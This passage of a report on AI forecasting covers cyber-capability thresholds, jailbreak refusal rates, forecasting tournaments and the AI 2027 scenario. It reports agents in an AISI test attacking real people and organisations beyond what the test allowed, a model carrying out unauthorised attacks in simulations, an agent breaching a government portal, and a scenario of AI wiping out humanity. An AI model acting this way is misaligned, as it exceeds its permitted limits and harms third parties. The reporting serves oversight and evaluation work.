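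Recent events offer a rough check on how much warning the tests give. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform cyberattacks within months. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

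The NCSC partly blamed cheap, capable open models for the rise. In the summer, AISI had found that the best of these performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An ability that first appeared in a closed model in April might reach open models between August and November, which fits the timing. However, the NCSC also said attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so they may not have needed the advanced abilities AISI measured in April. If the usual gap holds, a test of the leading closed model gives other organisations about half a year to prepare.

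### Who sets the thresholds

Companies have written most of the thresholds themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High" in a dangerous field, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, because the model could cause harm even before release. For cyberattacks, "Critical" roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human help.

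Anthropic's policy also links stronger precautions to what its models can do. In May 2025 the company tightened security and safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. This was sensible because developers who wait for proof that a model is dangerous will act late whenever the tests understate its abilities.

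Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must define their own tiers of risk in terms of measurable abilities, including at least one tier that their models have not yet reached. They must also estimate when they expect a model to reach that tier, which adds a forecast to the signpost. If a company decides that the risk from a model is unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead.

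A company has a conflict of interest when it sets the threshold, runs the tests and loses money if the model fails. It can also change its rules. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators instead decide in advance how much risk society will tolerate, and that independent experts audit the companies' calculations. Nuclear regulators have long worked in a similar way, though they have much better data on how reactors fail than anyone has on how AI fails.

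### When a threshold changed a release

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cyberattack, the first model to reach that level under its framework. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reported that the rating led OpenAI to delay public access and add new internal containment measures. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reported that the model solved 39 per cent of Irregular's hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the top category.

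OpenAI also strengthened the safeguards. In its own tests with known ways of getting round the rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor. But a determined criminal can try more than once. Ten attempts would give a 59 per cent chance of at least one success if each were independent, though in practice they are not. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as high-risk. Repeated attempts might get someone flagged, which is a good reason to use flagging as well as refusals.

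In this case the threshold did lead to precautions, but it did not keep the model off the market, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with the same "Critical" rating. Whether that was reasonable depends on how well the safeguards work, and outsiders have limited evidence about this. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, but with the safeguards switched off, so the Zero Energy result shows what the safeguards have to prevent but doesn't measure how well they work.

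OpenAI also described its model more favourably than AISI did. It said GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within the limits it was given. On 28 September, almost four weeks after the launch, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out certain unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. OpenAI and AISI used different tests, so a model could improve on one and get worse on the other. But anyone who read only OpenAI's account at the launch would not have learned of AISI's finding.

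### When the test itself causes harm

Testing an AI for a dangerous ability can do damage if the test goes wrong, a risk that reading about social change for a life insurer did not carry. In July 2026, AISI gave several AI agents a security challenge 122 times. It allowed them to use the internet and switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of those runs, according to CPO Magazine, an agent attempted harmful activity beyond what the test allowed. There were 19 instances in all, some aimed at real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17.

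AISI said that its security monitoring flagged unusual activity on the morning of 28 July and that its staff began reviewing it within minutes. But the first instance was on 25 July, so some of the behaviour went unnoticed for up to three days. AISI later published an account of the incident, tightened its security and investigated why Mythos 5 behaved that way.

The case is a strong argument for safer test environments. Evaluators still have good reason to test, because an agent that attacks outsiders during an evaluation might also do so while working for a customer who is watching less closely.

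### Warnings that nobody had to act on

The British government can react quickly. On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy result, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC advised IT departments to expose less to the internet and install security updates within hours. The NCSC had helped with the test and prepared advice, so AISI had somebody ready to follow up its work, unlike the scanners that Jon Day reviewed in 2013.

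But the NCSC was giving advice, and a water company that ignores it may face no consequences until criminals attack. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's findings will inform policy and help companies strengthen their safeguards. It mentions no result that would oblige a minister or a company to act, and it favours flexible regulation over "rigid, one-size-fits-all rules". Flexibility is useful in a field where AISI had to revise its main trend within three months. But it also leaves AISI in much the same position as Mark Walport before the pandemic, because nobody has to respond to its warnings.

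Reports of actual incidents can take even longer to arrive than test results. The Australian government learned of the OpenAI agent's June 2026 breach of its Medicare portal only in September, at least nine weeks later. Until then, officials could not check what the agent had reached or warn other departments to look for something similar.

A delay like this can happen because a company has not noticed what its agent did, in which case it needs better monitoring, or because it knows and keeps quiet, in which case a legal deadline would help. The EU's Code gives companies that sign it five days to make a first report after they learn that their model has contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach. A deadline that starts at that point does little to improve monitoring, and could even give companies a reason to monitor less closely.

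The reports under the Code also go to European authorities. OpenAI could have told the EU within five days of a breach in Australia, and the Australian government might still not have learned of it for months unless the EU had passed the news on.

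## How well have predictions about AI held up?

Forecasting tournaments are the main alternative to scenarios as a way of preparing for AI. The organisers ask people for probabilities and later score each person against what happened. Most scenario planners give no probabilities, so they can't be scored this way. AI forecasters have been scored several times, and most of them, including the experts, expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

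### How a tournament keeps score

Philip Tetlock's first study of political experts covered 284 people. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, turned his approach into a contest. Five research teams gave daily probabilities on the same questions about world events, such as whether a leader would lose power by a given date.

The contest used a measure that the meteorologist Glenn Brier had devised in 1950 for weather forecasts. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, subtract that from the probability, and square the result. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. (IARPA added together the errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures but does not change who wins.)

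Because the errors are squared, forecasters can expect the lowest, and therefore best, score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose the baker thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that more passengers will use her station next year. If she says so, her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and says 100 per cent, it rises to 0.20, and if she hedges with 50 per cent, it rises to 0.25.

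AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested AI models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The best models had better Brier scores than the site's crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading AI systems were statistically level with top human forecasters by July 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Officials most need answers to such questions because they want to know what a policy would change.

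### The tournament on existential risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines* describes the 169 participants as a mix of subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on short-term questions. Over four months they made forecasts alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

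Events had settled 38 of the 172 questions by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of them concerned what AI could do:

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
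| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the gold medal alone, a forecast of 2.3 per cent gets a Brier score of about 0.95, and one of 8.6 per cent gets about 0.84. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. But all four results depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate failures.

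The participants were not cautious about every technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, because individual errors often cancelled out.

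The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose views about human extinction deserved more trust. AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. People who scored well on the settled questions were about as worried as people who scored badly. The scores therefore don't yet show whose views to trust more, though this may change when more questions fall due in 2030.

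### Asking the experts for a date

Surveys reach many more specialists than tournaments can, but respondents have less reason to think hard. In the largest survey, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, Katja Grace and her colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median forecast for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform people at every task, was 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so many researchers had probably learned something about how fast the field was moving.

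The same researchers gave a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour, 48 years earlier than in the previous survey. That is still 69 years after 2047, their date for machines being able to do every task better than people. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by the time employers would need to adopt the machines, but the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. If machines can do every task better than people by 2047, it is hard to see which occupation would remain impossible to automate for decades afterwards. Much of the gap probably comes from asking about "tasks" in one question and "occupations" in the other, which is a reason not to plan around either date.

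The Forecasting Research Institute now questions the same panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years, so that a change in the answers is less likely to come from a change in who answered. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on the April and May 2026 round, which defined AGI as a system on sale that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

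Because of the word "if", someone who gave both of the median expert's answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent.

One of the panel's short-term forecasts began to look dated before the survey closed. Participants estimated the longest software task, by METR's measure, that AI would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from that result, but the median expert did not expect AI to reach it until 2030.

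### Todd's scorecard

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers who sits on the panel, compared eighteen months of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to eighteen months.

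Todd included his own mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel. The score was 40 per cent at the end of 2025 and reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He had not expected a score that high until about 2030.

| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
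|---|---|---|
| Todd: score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Most of the panel: share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
| Todd: chance that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027 | 7% | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

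Hardly anyone foresaw the last of these. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a problem of that rank was about 2054. The institute's own panel was closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven questions for which an American institute offers a million dollars each. A 60 per cent forecast is not bad for something that happens, though the panel clearly did not expect it within a year or so.

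Todd blames two errors for his underestimates of AI progress. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often picked a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. Going from 2 to 4 per cent may take about as much progress as going from 10 to 20, so scores that rise slowly at first can then rise quickly. A model that went from 2 to 4 per cent in six months could therefore score above 6 per cent six months later.

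The record is more mixed than Todd's title suggests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. Forecasters were also close on several other tests, but they were 20 percentage points too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks. They were too high on a well-known test of fixing software bugs, predicting 88 per cent when the best model got 81. Todd himself notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

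An earlier Metaculus contest showed a similar split. According to an analysis for the funder Open Philanthropy, participants underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. So the shared error has mostly been about AI's capabilities, and much less about its economic effects.

### How *AI 2027* was built

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combined the two rival methods. It tells a story, as a scenario planner would, but fills it with dates and numbers that readers can check. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the content with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who leads the all-time rankings of a RAND forecasting contest. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote it to make it more readable.

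AI 2027 was written in sequence, starting with the period up to mid-2025, then what would follow from it, and so on to an ending. That draft was then discarded and the process repeated. The scenario draws on about 25 role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 readers. Its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend straight lines for computing power, algorithms and test scores. AI 2027 warns that its guesses become much less certain after that.

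In the story, an American company called OpenBrain builds AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 per cent faster than they would without AI. China steals the company's most advanced model, the race intensifies, and by the end of 2027 AI is better than people at everything. In one ending the companies keep racing and AI wipes out humanity. In the other they slow down and people keep control, though Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that power would then lie with a small group of technology magnates and American officials.

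The group thought 2027 was the most likely year, but many readers took it to be the date the group expected. The most likely year is different from the median, the date by which they thought there was an even chance. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, each of the next four years 15 per cent, and later years the remaining 20, the most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative chance does not reach a half until 2029. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario appeared, and the others' medians were later still. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about a fifth of possible futures would move faster.

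In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended telling one detailed story. He said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through specific events is useful even when that particular sequence is improbable.

### The argument over the timeline model

A statistical model accompanied the story to show that 2027 was plausible. It estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any programming its best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods started from METR's finding that AI could complete 15-minute tasks 80 per cent of the time in early 2025. In the simulations, this task length first doubled in 4.5 months. In about 40 per cent of them, each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

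In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a physicist who writes as titotal examined the code and objected most strongly to the assumption that each doubling of task length takes less time than the last. The formula, which the OECD later used for its fastest scenario, makes task lengths in AI 2027's model infinite before the end of 2029, whatever their starting length. One of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need to manage tasks of a month and a half, while Lifland thought ten years, 80 times longer. The ten-year requirement would add 28 months to the wait if every doubling took 4.5 months, but it adds fewer than eight when the doublings get shorter.

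The second and more complicated method began by fitting a curve to results from a test of AI research skill, but titotal found that the code never used the curve. It used estimates that the forecasters had typed in themselves. Kokotajlo and Alexander shared a graph as the model's prediction, but the graph did not come from the model, and Lifland agreed that it misrepresented the model. titotal also drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, with dates for the superhuman coder ranging from within a year to never.

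The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* conceded several errors. The group, which Kokotajlo leads, paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each for finding mistakes. On Lifland's assumptions, the corrections moved the simpler method's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent. The group still defended its assumption that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can complete would take less time than the last. It argued that an AI better than people at every task would succeed at tasks of any length, and that task lengths could only reach that point by growing ever faster.

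It also argued that people cannot avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school is betting on what lawyers will do afterwards, even without putting a number on it. titotal preferred plans that would work in almost any outcome, which is close to what scenario planners recommend. The group agreed, but replied that such plans must also work if AGI arrives soon.

We can now compare the assumptions with one later measurement. About fourteen and a half months passed between the release of the model with the 15-minute result and METR's figure for Mythos Preview:

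| Assumption | Task length by May 2026 |
|---|---|
| A doubling every 7 months, METR's original long-run trend | About 1 hour |
| A doubling every 4.5 months | About 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 4.5 months at first, then 10 per cent less each time | About 3 hours 15 minutes |
| METR's measurement | 3 hours 6 minutes |

This is a good result for the assumption that titotal attacked most. It doesn't prove the formula right, because METR's measurements are noisy and a steady doubling every four months would fit them just as well. The two curves diverge sharply only later. titotal was right about the bugs and that the 2025 evidence was not enough to choose between the curves, but anyone who concluded from the critique that the forecast was too fast would have been further from the truth a year later.

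### Marking the predictions for 2025 and 2026

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their group's forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the pace of each measure with the pace in the story, and estimated that progress across all the measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. At that rate, a year of events in the story takes about eighteen months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

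Results varied widely around the average. The story predicted that AI's score on a test of fixing software bugs would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The estimate of how much AI was speeding up research was lower than the story's, mainly because the group decided it had overestimated the speed-up at the start. The average would have been 75 per cent, not 65, if the group had weighted every prediction equally instead of grouping similar ones first.

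The group judged most of its descriptions of 2025 correct, though descriptions are easier to grade generously than numbers. Those it judged correct included the prediction that computer-using assistants would "struggle to get widespread usage" while programming agents began to change the programming profession.

By the autumn of 2026, events had overtaken the story in some respects. The story gave its leading company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's at about $65 billion. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the story. That conclusion rests on evidence from one company,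 and the estimate is uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

Other parts of *AI 2027* are harder to check. In the scenario, China begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 and builds a secure zone for its best researchers beside a nuclear power station. A government reading the scenario would care more about whether this was right than about whether OpenBrain's revenue was, but an outsider might not learn of such a decision for years.

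The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. After it released a new model at the end of 2025, newspapers reported that it now expected the danger later, and the group objected in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the coverage contained substantial errors. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group also began using AI companies' revenue and their programmers' gains in speed in its forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it did so because nobody knew what task length would amount to full automation.

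In November all of the forecasters said that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group now believed was happening. Critics had accused these forecasters, who thought about little else, of expecting too much too soon, but they had expected too little. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but the size of this change is a reason for caution about such forecasts.

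### When everyone is wrong in the same direction

Combining forecasts cancels out errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Suppose five experts had predicted the FrontierMath score for late 2026 as 15, 25, 32, 40 and 50 per cent. The median would be 32, and the real figure was 94. Asking another fifty people with the same view of AI would make the median more stable, but it would still be far too low.

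Scenario planners hope to avoid this problem by describing several futures instead of averaging opinions, but they usually ask experts how far apart the scenarios should be. If these five experts had set the range, a planner might have written a slow scenario at 15 per cent and a fast one at 50, and the actual result would have exceeded the fast one. This is probably why all three official sets of AI scenarios included a slow future that AI had already partly overtaken.

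Scenario sets still have an advantage, because a writer can include a future that experts think unlikely. Most of the specialists the OECD consulted favoured its two middle scenarios, but the OECD published the fastest one anyway. *AI 2027* described faster progress than most of its writers expected, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. An official who prepared for that scenario in 2025 would have been less surprised by 2026 than one who prepared for the median survey answer.

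Planners could use past forecasting errors to decide how widely their scenarios should range. If earlier forecasts of AI's abilities were usually too low, the fastest scenario should go well beyond what the contributors expect. Planners could also compare each scenario with a simple extension of the current trend, since the tournament's participants did not forecast more accurately than that method. But a forecast based on a trend may also be too low, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she extended METR's long-run trend, raised the result slightly in case the recent speed-up lasted, and predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete 24-hour tasks half the time. By early March the estimated task length had jumped from about five hours to twelve, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative.

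Making every scenario faster would be a mistake, though. The recent misses share a cause, so they are weak evidence that the next miss will be in the same direction, and forecasters who correct for the last surprise can overshoot. Forecasters have also been right so far that the economy would carry on much as before. A set of scenarios that always pairs rapid progress with mass unemployment would leave out the combination seen since 2025, in which AI improved very fast and most jobs stayed.

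### Forecasts that change what happens

A forecast about AI can affect what it predicts, because it can reach the people who build AI. Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, and the group behind it gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read it. titotal had seen people base life decisions on it.

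The forecast's influence could make it less likely or more likely to come true. A reader who believes that AI may escape human control in 2027 has a reason to support a pause, which would make the forecast false. A reader who believes that whoever leads in 2027 will dominate the world has a reason to go faster, and so does an investor who expects enormous revenue. The story could encourage either response, since it describes both a disaster and an American lead over China that is worth stealing. Sarma and colleagues list this feedback among the limits of AGI forecasting, but nobody seems to have measured it. AI companies were racing and raising money before April 2025, so the effect of one website may be small.

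Forecasters can partly protect themselves by making conditional forecasts, as Lifland and colleagues did in November when they assumed no deliberate slowdown. For example, a forecaster might put the chance that AI systems that do research better than people arrive in 2027 at 60 per cent without a pause and 10 per cent with one. If a pause has a 30 per cent chance, the overall figure is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 per cent. If publishing the forecast frightens governments and doubles the chance of a pause, the overall figure drops to 30 per cent, but the two conditional forecasts stay the same.

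Only one of the two conditions will occur, so events can never test both. After a pause, it would be hard to tell a warning that worked from a false alarm. The best evidence would then be the predictions forecasters had recorded beforehand about the months before the pause, such as the length of tasks AI would complete and how much it would speed up research.
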